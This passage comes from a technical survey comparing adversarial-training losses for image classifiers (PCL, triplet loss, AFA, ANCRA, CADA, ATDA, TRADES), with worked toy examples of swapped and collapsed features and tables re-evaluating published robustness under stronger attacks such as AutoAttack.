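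| Layer 5 (last hidden layer) | 91.11 | 47.02 | 13.56 |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 90.63 | 55.36 | 20.70 |
| Layers 3, 4 and 5 | 90.45 | 67.71 | 27.23 |

Applying the loss at the first layer lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and adds no robustness to PGD. Features there describe edges and colours, which classes such as frogs and ships share, so the network cannot separate these features by class without losing useful information. Applying the loss at the last hidden layer does not reduce clean accuracy, and applying it to each additional deep layer raises accuracy under PGD by about seven points.

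With PGD training added, the network reached 91.89% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under PGD. At a budget of 0.02 it scored 58.5%, ten points above Mądry and colleagues' network. These results were strong for 2019, but the attack used only ten short steps.

Some of the results look odd even without a stronger attack. PGD training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here clean accuracy rose by more than a point. The PGD-trained network also scored 74.9% under FGSM, 28 points more than under PGD, whereas Mądry and colleagues found a gap of about ten points. A gap this wide suggests that the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the loss nearby.

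Mustafa and colleagues argue that their defence does not mask gradients, because iterative attacks beat FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and a large enough perturbation brings accuracy to zero. They also attacked the joint loss instead of the cross-entropy, which lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 44.75%. This test is useful because the prototype loss still has a gradient when the softmax probabilities have saturated, but it otherwise used the same short attack.

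They also compared PCL with ATDA at ATDA's perturbation budget of 4/255, and report 69.4% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, against 58.1% for ATDA. They say they used ATDA's model settings. But PCL's clean accuracies in this comparison on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST are the same as those of the networks in their main results, so some of the gain may come from a larger network.

### Proposition 2 and the scale of the features

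The theoretical argument for PCL is based on the region of features that each image's attacked copies can reach within the budget $\epsilon$. Let $\rho$ be the largest distance from the centre of any such region to its edge. By Proposition 2 in the paper, if the closest samples of different classes are more than $2\rho$ apart, the decision boundary is guaranteed to be robust within the budget.

Under that condition the regions of different classes cannot overlap, so some boundary separates them, but the trained classifier may use a different one. Suppose one class has features at 0 and 10 with its prototype at 5, the other has a single feature at 16 that is also its prototype, and an attack can move any feature by up to $\rho = 2$. The closest samples of different classes are 6 apart, which is more than $2\rho = 4$. But the boundary midway between the prototypes is at 10.5, so an attack that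 moves the feature at 10 to 12 crosses it.

A bigger problem is that the loss measures only one of the two quantities in the proposition. It rewards a large distance between classes, but no term in it measures $\rho$, and both depend on the scale of the features. For any positive $s$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}}(s\,h,\; s\,c) = s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PC}}(h, c).$$

In the earlier example, the prototypes are at 0 and 10, and an attack moves an image from 1 to 6. Doubling every feature and prototype puts the prototypes at 0 and 20, and the attack then moves the image from 2 to 12, which is still nearer to the wrong prototype. Yet the clean loss falls from −18 to −36, and the loss on the attacked image falls from −8 to −16. Once the average loss is negative, the network can lower it without limit by scaling up the features and prototypes.

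If the features double and the final linear layer halves its weights, every logit stays the same, so every attack on the cross-entropy works exactly as before. If the final layer does not compensate, the logits grow, and large logits can stall PGD in the way Croce and Hein described. Nothing in the loss limits the growth of the features, though in practice weight decay or the end of training would eventually stop it.

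The argument needs a bound on how fast the features change with the input. Suppose that for some constant $K$,

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\|_2 \le K\,\|x-x'\|_\infty$$

for all images, which makes $K$ a Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. An attack within the budget can then move the features by at most $K\epsilon$. If a clean image lies within $r$ of its own prototype, and every other prototype is at least $D$ from that one, the nearest-prototype classifier is certain to resist the attack when

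$$D > 2\,(r + K\epsilon).$$

With $D = 10$ and $r = 1$, for example, $K\epsilon$ must be less than 4. Doubling the features doubles $D$, $r$ and $K$ together, so it no longer helps. A training method could enforce the condition by limiting the weights of each layer, or encourage it by penalising $K$. Rescaling all the features to length 1 stops the loss from falling without limit, but it does not enforce the condition, because an attack could still move an image's features from one side of the sphere to the other.

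Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, show that a network can separate the classes more widely and still have a steeper slope. They trained one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary cross-entropy and another with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls clean images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. After rescaling the features to a common range, the smallest distance between images of different classes was 1.4 for the first network and 3.5 for the second. But the contrastive network's output changed more than six times as fast in the worst direction they could find (0.207 against 0.032), and its accuracy was 17.9% under PGD and 0.02% under AutoAttack. A network trained with standard adversarial training had a smaller separation than either, but its slope was only 0.009.

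Instead of bounding $K$, we can attack the images during training and apply the separation loss to the resulting features. This makes the loss depend on how far an attack can move the features, but it gives no guarantee, since a stronger attack may move them further. PCL does this when combined with adversarial training. The methods below do it by design, and they also use quantities that do not grow with the features.

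| Method | What the loss moves | Pulled towards | Pushed away from | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL | Every training image | Prototype of its class | All other prototypes | Raw distances |
| Triplet loss | An attacked image | A clean image of its class | The nearest clean image of another class | Angles |
| AFA | An attacked image | All clean images of its class in the batch | All clean images of other classes in the batch | Angles |
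| ANCRA | An image attacked to look like another class | Nothing | The class it imitates | Probabilities |

### Triplet loss

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, began by plotting the features of attacked images. Under PGD, the features of an attacked truck moved in among those of clean birds, and this still happened to a lesser degree after adversarial training or ALP. Their method, TLA (Triplet Loss Adversarial training), uses an attacked image $x'$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same class and a clean image $x_n$ of another class:

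$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TLA}} = -\log p_y(x') + \lambda_1\Big[d(x',x_p) - d(x',x_n) + m\Big]_+ + \lambda_2\big(\|h(x')\|_2+\|h(x_p)\|_2+\|h(x_n)\|_2\big).$$

The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ replace negative values with zero. The distance $d$ is 1 minus the absolute cosine between two penultimate feature vectors. On CIFAR-10, the margin $m$ is 0.03, $\lambda_1$ is 2 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.001. If an attacked truck image has a cosine of 0.7 with a clean truck image and 0.8 with a clean bird image, the bracket is $0.3 - 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.13$. Once the cosine with the truck exceeds the cosine with the bird by 0.03, the bracket is zero and stops changing the features. Doubling the features leaves the angles unchanged and increases the last term, so minimising this loss does not encourage larger features.

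The positive $x_p$ is a random image from the true class of $x'$, not the clean image that $x'$ was made from. The negative is the closest image of another class in a sample of clean images, because a random image from another class is usually too far from $x'$ to contribute any gradient. The attack is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy.

Mao and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust accuracies below are for 20-step PGD with 20 random restarts.

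| Training | Clean (%) | PGD with restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 45.21 |
| ALP | 89.79 | 45.98 |
| TLA, random negative | 81.02 | 45.55 |
| TLA, clean anchor and attacked positive | 86.19 | 49.15 |
| TLA | 86.21 | 50.03 |

With random negatives, TLA is no more robust than standard adversarial training and loses six points of clean accuracy. Choosing the nearest negative instead recovers almost all of the lost accuracy and adds 4.5 points of robustness. The number of candidates searched matters much less, and accuracy under PGD-20 stayed between 50.2% and 51.2% for 250 to 2,000 candidates. The run with 500 candidates in this comparison had 88.3% clean accuracy, while the main model had 86.2% with the same number. Differences of a point or two may therefore be noise, including the small advantage of making the attacked image the anchor (the image that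 appears in both distances).

The other settings hardly mattered on MNIST, where setting the margin to zero lowered the score by 0.1 points and moving the loss from the penultimate layer to the logits lowered it by 0.4.

TLA seems to have pulled attacked images toward their true class more than it pushed them away from the wrong one. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues divided the average distance from attacked images to clean images of their true class by the average distance between clean images of that class. This ratio was 1.34 after standard adversarial training and 1.19 after TLA. For attacked images that fooled the network, the corresponding ratio for the wrong class, which should be high, rose only from 1.05 to 1.09.

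### Adversarial Feature Alignment

TLA compares each attacked image with one positive and one negative. AFA, the method that Park and colleagues propose, compares it with every clean image in the batch. A small projection network turns the penultimate features into a vector $u(x)$ of length 1. For an attacked image $x'$, let $P$ be the set of clean images in the batch with the same label and $B$ the set of all clean images in the batch. The loss is

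$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{u(x')\cdot u(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in B} e^{u(x')\cdot u(a)/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.5$. The fraction is a softmax over the clean images, so the loss is low when $x'$ points in the same direction as its own class and away from the rest. With one positive at a cosine of 0.8 and one negative at 0.2, it is $\ln(1+e^{-1.2}) \approx 0.26$. If an attack swaps the two cosines, it rises to 1.46. It cannot go below 0.02 in this example, because a cosine must lie between −1 and 1.

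The full objective adds the same kind of loss on clean images, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$:

$$\min_\theta \;\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_2\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFA}}(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \lambda_1 = 1,\;\lambda_2 = 2.$$

Here the attack maximises the contrastive loss itself, using the perturbation that moves the features furthest from their own class and closest to others, whether or not the prediction changes. The feature extractor trains on this objective for 400 epochs and is then frozen. A linear classifier replaces the projection network and trains on PGD images, for five epochs on CIFAR-10.

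The main ablation compares AFA with two other ways of combining supervised contrastive learning and attacks, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss on clean images, cross-entropy on attacked ones | 84.46 | 41.42 |
| Contrastive loss with attacked anchors, positives and negatives | 87.60 | 43.04 |
| AFA | 91.01 | 57.77 |

The comparison with the middle row is more informative because both versions had the same pre-training and fine-tuning, whereas the version in the top row trained for only 100 epochs and had no separate pre-training. Park and colleagues explain the 15-point gap with the middle row by saying that clean positives and negatives are accurate reference points for where an attacked image's class lies in feature space, while attacked ones have themselves been moved out of position.

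Most of the benefit comes from the attacked images. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, AFA still reached 90.9% clean and 54.1% PGD accuracy. With $\lambda_2 = 0$, clean accuracy was 31.5% and PGD accuracy was zero, because the linear classifier could not learn from attacked images whose features pre-training had not aligned.

AFA's accuracy also depends on which versions of each image it attacks, a choice its theory does not cover. Each batch contains three versions of every image, the original and two random transformations, and AFA attacks two of the three. When Park and colleagues attacked only the original, clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 64.7% and PGD accuracy from 57.7% to 38.1%.

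Under that theory, features are aligned if the smallest distance between classes is greater than the largest distance within a class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image then makes no errors. Unlike PCL's loss, this condition does not depend on scale. AFA was far from meeting it on CIFAR-10, where the smallest distance between classes was 3.7 and the largest within a class was 18.1. On CIFAR-100, the nearest-image classifier correctly labelled 35.7% of clean images with AFA's features and 48.9% with those of TRADES, so AFA's features were worse aligned by that test.

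Park and colleagues report 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for AFA on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% for TRADES at $\beta = 6$. This probably overstates AFA's lead, because their TRADES network lost 11 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, whereas the larger TRADES network tested by Levi and colleagues lost about three. AFA's accuracy also rose slightly as PGD took more steps, which should not happen if the attack is working properly. When Park and colleagues added AFA to a much stronger TRADES recipe with a million generated training images, clean accuracy rose from 90.9% to 91.8% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 63.1% to 62.9%.

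### ANCRA

*Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the classes with a penalty on probabilities. Its method, ANCRA, combines an "asymmetric negative contrast" with a change to the network called reverse attention. ANCRA can be added to standard adversarial training, TRADES or MART.

For a clean image $x$, such as a ship, the negative $x^o$ is an image of another class, such as a frog, that a targeted PGD attack has altered to look like a ship. If the network predicts the same class $s$ for both, the penalty is

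$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ANC}} = \alpha\sqrt{\bar p_s(x)\,p_s(x^o)} + (1-\alpha)\sqrt{p_s(x)\,\bar p_s(x^o)},$$

and otherwise it is zero. A bar marks a value that sends back no gradient. The asymmetry is there because a symmetric push would also drive the real ship away from the frog, possibly out of the ship class. Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, so only the frog moves. If the ship has a probability of 0.9 for "ship" and the frog 0.64, the penalty is $\sqrt{0.576} \approx 0.76$, and training lowers it by reducing the frog's 0.64. In effect, this is a classification loss on a second attacked image. It resembles the term in MART that penalises the most likely wrong class. The full loss adds it to the chosen adversarial training loss with a weight of 3.

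Reverse attention multiplies each penultimate feature by the final layer's weight for one class, $s$, and passes the result through the final layer again. Class $s$ is the true label in training and the network's first-pass prediction at test time. Without the bias, the new score for $s$ is $\sum_i W_{si}^2\,h_i(x)$. The squared weights are never negative, so if the features are not negative either, no feature can lower the score of the first prediction on the second pass.

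This makes the final output a bad target for an attack. With standard adversarial training as the base, ANCRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.1% on clean images to 89.0% under PGD, so the attack was not working. Zhou and colleagues therefore also attacked the first-pass probabilities, which lowered the PGD accuracy to 54.4%. For the version based on TRADES, PGD accuracy fell from 83.0% to 61.7%. Under a similarly adapted AutoAttack, the gain over TRADES on WRN-34-10 was only 1.2 points.

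The component ablation uses these adapted attacks for the versions with reverse attention.

| Training (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Clean (%) | PGD, 40 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 78.92 | 48.40 |
| TRADES with the negative contrast | 80.77 | 54.18 |
| TRADES with reverse attention | 80.46 | 61.59 |
| TRADES with both | 81.70 | 61.68 |

The row with only the negative contrast is the best evidence for separation, because reverse attention cannot distort it. However, its gain of 5.8 points under PGD is partly due to a weak baseline. All these networks used a learning rate of 0.01. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained TRADES with a rate of 0.1, and it reached 82.5% accuracy on clean images and 52.2% under PGD. Compared with that network, the one with only the negative contrast is two points better under PGD and nearly two points worse on clean images. Adding the negative contrast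 to reverse attention gained only 0.1 points under PGD.

The choice of negatives made little difference in ANCRA. Zhou and colleagues compared targeted attacks, random images of other classes, and images that the network confuses with the class of $x$. At each version's best checkpoint, PGD accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 63.1%, with random negatives at 62.6%. In TLA, by contrast, replacing the nearest negative with a random one removed nearly all the benefit. One possible reason is that reverse attention provides most of ANCRA's gain, so the quality of the negatives matters less.

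### Prototype and contrastive methods of 2025 and 2026

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, remove PCL's freedom to scale its prototypes. Their method, Adv-DPNP, keeps every prototype on a sphere of fixed radius $\alpha$, so no two can be more than $2\alpha$ apart. The prototypes are also the weights of the final layer, and the main loss is

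$$-\log p_y(x) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|h(x)-c_y\|_2^2, \qquad p_j(x) \propto e^{c_j\cdot h(x)/\alpha}.$$

Other terms push each prototype away from its nearest rival and make the predictions for clean and attacked images agree. Both clean and attacked images train the feature extractor, but only clean images move the prototypes. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues argue that letting attacked images move the prototypes made them unstable in earlier methods, including those with polytope constraints like PCL's. They report higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and describe their method's robustness as competitive.

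Methods now commonly push away only the nearest wrong class. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), which studies very small synthetic training sets, uses a contrastive loss that pulls attacked images towards clean images of their class and pushes them mainly away from the closest wrong class. It reasons that an attack succeeds as soon as one wrong class scores higher than the right one, so robustness depends on the closest wrong class. PCL averages over all the wrong classes, so on CIFAR-100 the closest one gets only 1/99 of the weight.

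Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, tests a classifier based on distances to class centres. In a ResNet-34 trained without attacks, it stayed accurate under a small perturbation that made an ordinary linear classifier collapse. Wang's explanation is that a given change in the features usually alters a distance by a smaller percentage than it alters a linear score. But the predicted class depends on the difference between scores, and the nearest-centre rule is itself a linear classifier, so for fixed features and centres an ordinary final layer can make exactly the same decisions. The advantage must therefore come from the features the network learns with each classifier, or from an attack that works less well on distance scores.

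Wang's own method adds a distance-based classifier to networks that have already had adversarial training. This classifier combines long-term class centres with centres computed from the current batch using the original classifier's predictions. A tiny change to an image can flip one of these predictions and shift a centre abruptly, which makes the gradients misleading for an attacker. Wang acknowledges this and tests the method with attacks built on several substitute models, including the original linear classifier.

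Other papers question whether the classes should be as far apart as possible in every direction. *CCAR* (2026) gives each class its own block of feature dimensions instead of spreading all classes evenly through the space, and argues that the nearly empty dimensions between blocks can absorb a perturbation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that robust networks benefit from features that several classes share, as cars and trucks share wheels. In a 200-epoch adversarial training run on CIFAR-10, the network relied on shared features most clearly around epoch 108, when its robust test accuracy peaked. After that, it moved towards features specific to one class and began to memorise the training images. A shared feature raises the score of the wrong class as well as the right one, so a loss that keeps pushing the classes apart would tend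 to remove it.

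## Which failures can each loss detect?

The losses of TRADES, ALP and ATDA are higher for a network in which an attack swaps two classes than for one that resists the attack. CADA's loss is the same for both networks, and so is PCL's when it trains on clean images alone. A network can also fail by mapping every image to the same point. This minimises every penalty that compares clean images with attacked ones, so only the terms that classify images or separate classes can prevent it. A small two-class example shows both failures.

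### Two classes that trade places

Suppose a network maps every clean image of class A to the features (2, 0) and every clean image of class B to (−2, 0). Its final layer computes the logits $(z, -z)$, where $z$ is the first coordinate, so it assigns probability 0.982 to the correct class for every clean image, and clean accuracy is 100%. An attack moves the features of every class A image to (−2, 0) and those of every class B image to (2, 0), which reduces robust accuracy to 0%. If the network were aligned, each attacked image would keep the features of its original, and both accuracies would be 100%.

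Attacks have a similar effect on undefended networks. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained well past perfect training accuracy. In these networks, the features of each class have shrunk almost to a point, and the points are as far apart in angle as possible. With two classes, they lie in opposite directions, as in the example. The researchers attacked CIFAR-10 training images to make the network classify each image as the next class in a cycle. Every attack succeeded, and the average features of the attacked images pointed in nearly the same directions as those of their target classes.

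The table gives the value of each penalty in the aligned and swapped networks. For PCL, the prototypes are at the clean features.

| Penalty | Aligned | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap (ATDA) | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance gap (ATDA) | 0 | 0 |
| Domain loss with the best discriminator (CADA) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin loss (ATDA) | 0.0003 | 0.69 |
| Squared logit distance (ALP) | 0 | 32 |
| KL divergence (TRADES) | 0 | 3.86 |
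| Prototype loss on an attacked image (PCL) | −8 | 0 |

The first three penalties do not detect the swap because they compare the clean and attacked groups only as wholes. In both groups, half the logit vectors are (2, −2) and half are (−2, 2), so the means and covariances agree. Each point also has equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so the best a discriminator can do is output 0.5 everywhere, which gives a squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. A constant output has no gradient with respect to the features, so the domain loss cannot move the attacked images back.

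ALP and TRADES compare each attacked image with its own original. For an image of class A, the logits change from (2, −2) to (−2, 2), so the squared distance is $4^2 + 4^2 = 32$. The KL divergence is

$$0.982\ln\frac{0.982}{0.018} + 0.018\ln\frac{0.018}{0.982} \approx 3.93 - 0.07 = 3.86 \text{ nats}.$$

The prototype loss of a clean image of class A is $0 - (4 + 4) = -8$. After the attack, the image is 4 away from its own prototype and 0 away from the other, so its loss is $4 - (0 + 4) = 0$. PCL detects this increase only if the training batch contains attacked images.

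### Why matching distributions is not enough

The Wasserstein distance between two groups is the smallest average distance over all possible ways of pairing their members. In the swapped network, the best pairing matches attacked images of class A with clean images of class B, so the Wasserstein distance is 0, even though the features of each clean image and its own attacked version are 4 apart. The average distance between these real pairs can never be smaller than the Wasserstein distance, so bringing each pair together also brings the distributions together, but the distributions can match while the real pairs remain far apart.

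Yin and colleagues object that point-to-point measures, such as those in ALP and TRADES, do not guarantee well-aligned distributions. The objection is fair for hidden features, because two images can have different features and the same output. But if every attacked image has the same output as its original, the output distributions must also match.

Before CADA appeared, research on domain adaptation had shown that matching distributions can itself cause errors. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one domain consists of numbers between −1 and 0 and the other of numbers between 1 and 2. A simple classifier labels both perfectly. Shifting both domains onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions identical but gives each point opposite labels in the two domains, as with the swapped frogs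 and ships. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) has a similar example, in which two representations both bring the training objective to 0 but have very different errors on the new domain.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that perfect alignment forces errors when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows that, in that case, a useful representation cannot match both the overall distributions and those of each class. Neither result applies to adversarial training, because each attacked image has the same label as its original, so the class proportions are equal. A network can therefore match the overall distributions without swapping any classes, but the matching penalty is no lower for that solution than for one that matches them by swapping classes.

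### CADA's objective allows the swap

CADA's extra head might seem to rule out the swap, but the network does not use it at test time. In the swapped network, the head can use the logits $(-z, z)$, which give the right answer for every attacked image. With the weights that Hou and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the full objective is

$$\underbrace{0.018}_{\text{clean images}} + 0.5 \times \underbrace{0.018}_{\text{extra head}} + 0.5 \times \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{domain loss}} \approx 0.28.$$

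In the aligned network, the head can use $(z, -z)$ instead, and the total is also 0.28. CADA's objective therefore has the same value for a network that resists every attack and one that resists none. The CADA paper gives conflicting accounts of how to train the discriminator, but they don't affect this result because the two networks have identical feature distributions.

This failure follows from the equations, but Hou and colleagues did not observe it. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 71.6% of images correctly under PGD-20, which a fully swapped network could not do. They also trained a network on MNIST with the domain loss but no extra head, so training never used the labels of attacked images. The network's loss on PGD images rose quickly at first and then fell, and its accuracy on them became high. Training evidently tends to find the aligned solution.

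The feature plots are weaker evidence. They show clean and attacked images in separate panels, coloured by true class, and CADA's classes are almost perfectly separated in each. A network that swapped classes under attack would produce equally tidy plots, with each class in the wrong place in the attacked panels. Plotting clean and attacked images together would show the difference.

Giving the discriminator the true class, as AFD does, removes this loophole, because an image of class A at (−2, 0) must then be an attacked one. FAAT's discriminator predicts the domain and class together. Only clean images of class B and attacked images of class A lie at (−2, 0), so the probability it gives to "clean A" there approaches 0, and FAAT's penalty on that attacked image grows without limit. In the aligned network, the probability would be one half and the penalty 0.69.

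### How the other losses penalise the swap

ATDA avoids the problem by applying cross-entropy to attacked images through the classifier it uses at test time. This cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + e^4) \approx 4.02$ per attacked image in the swapped network, compared with 0.018 in the aligned one. In any network, a misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because its true class receives a probability of at most one half. The average cross-entropy on attacked images, divided by $\ln 2$, is therefore an upper limit on the share of those images that the network misclassifies. CADA's loss gives no such limit, because its cross-entropy on attacked images is computed from the extra head's output.

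ATDA's margin loss gives much less protection. In the aligned network, the class centres are at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), an L1 distance of 8 apart, so the loss is $\mathrm{softplus}(-8) \approx 0.0003$. In the swapped network, each class has half its images at each point, so the running average draws both centres to the origin. Every image is then equally far from both centres, and the loss is $\mathrm{softplus}(0) \approx 0.69$. The average loss would be 4.00 if the centres stayed at the clean logits, so the penalty shrinks as the centres move, even though the network still misclassifies every attacked image. Once the centres coincide, the margin loss has no gradient, because moving an image changes its distance to both centres equally.

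Song and colleagues added the margin loss to detect failures like this one, but here nearly all of the penalty comes from the cross-entropy on attacked images. The margin loss is about a sixth as large, even before it is multiplied by its weight of 1/3.

MART also relies mainly on its classification loss. It gives the KL term little weight when the clean prediction is confident, so at $\beta = 6$ the term contributes only 0.42, compared with 23.1 in TRADES. But its boosted cross-entropy on the attacked image is 8.04.

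When Mustafa and colleagues combine PCL with adversarial training, each batch contains both clean and attacked images. The average prototype loss is then −4 in the swapped network and −8 in the aligned one. The gradient pulls each attacked image towards its own class's prototype. However, moving the prototypes further apart would also lower the average loss, without correcting any predictions.

### When every image maps to the same point

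Suppose the network maps every image, clean or attacked, to (0, 0). Both logits are 0, so each class always gets a probability of 0.5. The mean gap, covariance gap, squared logit distance and KL divergence are all 0, and the discriminator still does no better than chance. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a constant representation makes any distance between the two distributions zero.

The cross-entropy is 0.69 on every image, so the classification terms penalise the collapse. In TRADES, only the clean cross-entropy penalises it, and a larger $\beta$ reduces that term's relative weight. Zhang and colleagues note that, in the toy example where labels alternate between narrow strips, as $\beta$ grows the TRADES solution tends to the classifier that always predicts "positive".

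Moving partway to collapse may also be an easy way to reduce the TRADES loss. At $\beta = 6$, the loss of the swapped network is 23.2. If the network keeps the swap but shrinks $z$ from 2 to 0.04, the loss falls to 0.67. The network still classifies every clean image correctly, though with a probability of only 0.52, and every attacked image incorrectly. Undoing the swap would lower the loss much further, to 0.018, but unlike shrinking the logits, it requires features that resist the attack.

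Collapse also affects the separation terms. If the PCL prototypes stay at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the prototype loss is −4 instead of −8, and its gradient pulls the two classes apart. Collapse puts all four combinations of domain and class at the same point, so FAAT's discriminator cannot separate them and FAAT's penalty rises from 0.69 to 1.39. AFD's penalty does not change, because its discriminator is given the class and predicts only the domain. ATDA's margin loss is again 0.69 with no gradient, since both centres are at the origin.

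In clean logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues directly penalise the distance between the logits of two random clean images, which usually belong to different classes. For a clean A and a clean B in this example, the penalty is 32 when the network classifies both correctly and 0 when all features collapse. To their surprise, the method produced high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN when they combined it with ordinary classification and noisy training images. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so its success does not show that mixing the classes is useful in itself.

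### What each loss detects

The table lists the terms in each full objective that are higher for the failed network than for the aligned one.

| Method | Terms that penalise swapped classes | Terms that penalise collapsed features |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Cross-entropy on attacked images | Cross-entropy on attacked images |
| TRADES | KL divergence | Clean cross-entropy |
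| ALP | Logit distance; cross-entropy on attacked images | Cross-entropy on clean and attacked images |
| MART | Boosted cross-entropy; KL divergence, but weakly | Boosted cross-entropy |
| ATDA | Cross-entropy on attacked images; margin loss | Cross-entropy on clean and attacked images; margin loss |
| CADA | None | Clean cross-entropy; extra head |
| AFD | Discriminator | Clean cross-entropy |
| DIAL-CE | Cross-entropy on attacked images | Cross-entropy on clean and attacked images |
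| DIAL-KL | KL divergence | Clean cross-entropy |
| FAAT | Cross-entropy on attacked images; discriminator | Cross-entropy on attacked images; discriminator |
| PCL, clean images only | None | Clean cross-entropy; prototype loss |
| PCL with adversarial training | Cross-entropy and prototype loss on attacked images | Cross-entropy and prototype loss on all images |

### What two points cannot show

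The example assumes that the attack always moves an image all the way to the other class. In a real network, the features change continuously with the pixels. If a full-sized perturbation moves an image's features from (2, 0) to (−2, 0), some smaller version of it must produce features with $z = 0$, where there are no clean images. A discriminator that was also given features from these weaker perturbations could detect the swap.

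The swap is also balanced. If the attack moved class A onto class B but left class B alone, the average attacked logits would be (−2, 2) instead of (0, 0), and ATDA's mean gap would be 2. The mean gap can therefore detect an attack that succeeds on one class but miss an attack that succeeds on both. Real attacks are rarely so balanced. When Su and colleagues ran attacks without fixing the target class, inputs were pushed into some wrong classes much more often than others. Even when they cycled evenly through the target classes, the attacked features were more spread out than the clean ones, and their average lengths varied between classes. A discriminator could use any of these differences to tell attacked features from clean ones.

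The features of a real class also do not always shrink to a point. Su and colleagues found that standard adversarial training gathered clean and attacked training images into tight clusters around the same class averages, much as in the aligned example. TRADES also brought both of its loss terms close to zero, but its features were about ten times as spread out by their measure. A low TRADES loss therefore does not require clusters as tight as those in the example. On test images, the features did not collapse to points under either ordinary or robust training.

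Some results depend on where the example puts the points. The triplet loss of Mao and colleagues uses the absolute value of the cosine, so it treats opposite directions as identical. The two classes in this example lie in opposite directions, so the triplet term is 0.03 whether or not they swap. If they were at right angles, the term would be 0 in the aligned network and 1.03 in the swapped one.

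The example also has only one layer of features. Su and colleagues found that early layers in undefended networks represent clean and attacked images similarly. Classifying attacked images by the nearest class average in those layers was about 40% accurate, even though the full network misclassified them all. The swap therefore develops in the later layers, and a penalty on the early ones would detect little.

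## Do the published rankings survive stronger attacks?

Some of the rankings survive. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks that the methods' inventors had released or sent them, TRADES, ATDA and the triplet method TLA each lost less than four points of robust accuracy. The robust accuracy of a released PCL network fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%. Croce and Hein did not test CADA, but its own results suggest that it was evaluated with weak attacks.

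### ATDA, CADA and PCL side by side

The CADA and PCL papers each compare their method with ATDA at ATDA's perturbation budget of 4/255, so one table can show all three sets of scores. All figures are percentages, and the clean and FGSM columns are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDA | Small convolutional network | 84.8 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 26.2 |
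| CADA | ResNet-18 | 86.5 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 30.3 |
| PCL | Probably ResNet-110 | 91.9 | 85.3 | 69.4 | 38.6 |

PCL leads on everything except PGD on CIFAR-10, where CADA leads. PCL also beats ATDA under PGD on SVHN (80.7% against 53.2%) and Fashion-MNIST (79.4% against 68.6%).

Nobody trained the three methods under the same conditions, though. Every ATDA figure in the two later papers matches Song and colleagues' published figure to the last decimal, so both groups evidently copied the scores instead of retraining ATDA. They then compared those scores with results from their own, larger networks. With ordinary training, the networks used for ATDA, CADA and PCL reach 86.9%, 92.7% and 90.8% clean accuracy, respectively. Relative to these baselines, ATDA lowered clean accuracy by about two points and CADA by about six, while PCL raised it by one.

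The training budgets differed too. Song and colleagues trained at the test budget, 4/255. The PCL networks trained on perturbations of up to 0.05, about three times that budget. CADA's clean accuracy here nearly matches that of its main CIFAR-10 network (86.55%), so Hou and colleagues probably reused that network, which they had trained at 0.031. Training on larger perturbations should help at 4/255, whatever the loss.

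### What AutoAttack changed

The next table gives Croce and Hein's results for six CIFAR-10 networks. Besides AutoAttack, they ran PGD for 100 steps with five restarts, once with a step size of a tenth of the budget and once with twice the budget. The budget is 4/255 for ATDA and about 8/255 for the others.

| Training | Clean (%) | Reported robust (%) | PGD, small steps (%) | PGD, large steps (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
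|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.93 | 46.46 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 56.24 | 53.08 |
| TLA | 86.21 | 50.03 | 49.71 | 50.69 | 47.41 |
| ATDA | 84.81 | 58.1 | 57.42 | 57.60 | 56.51 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 67.38 | 57.31 | 36.64 |
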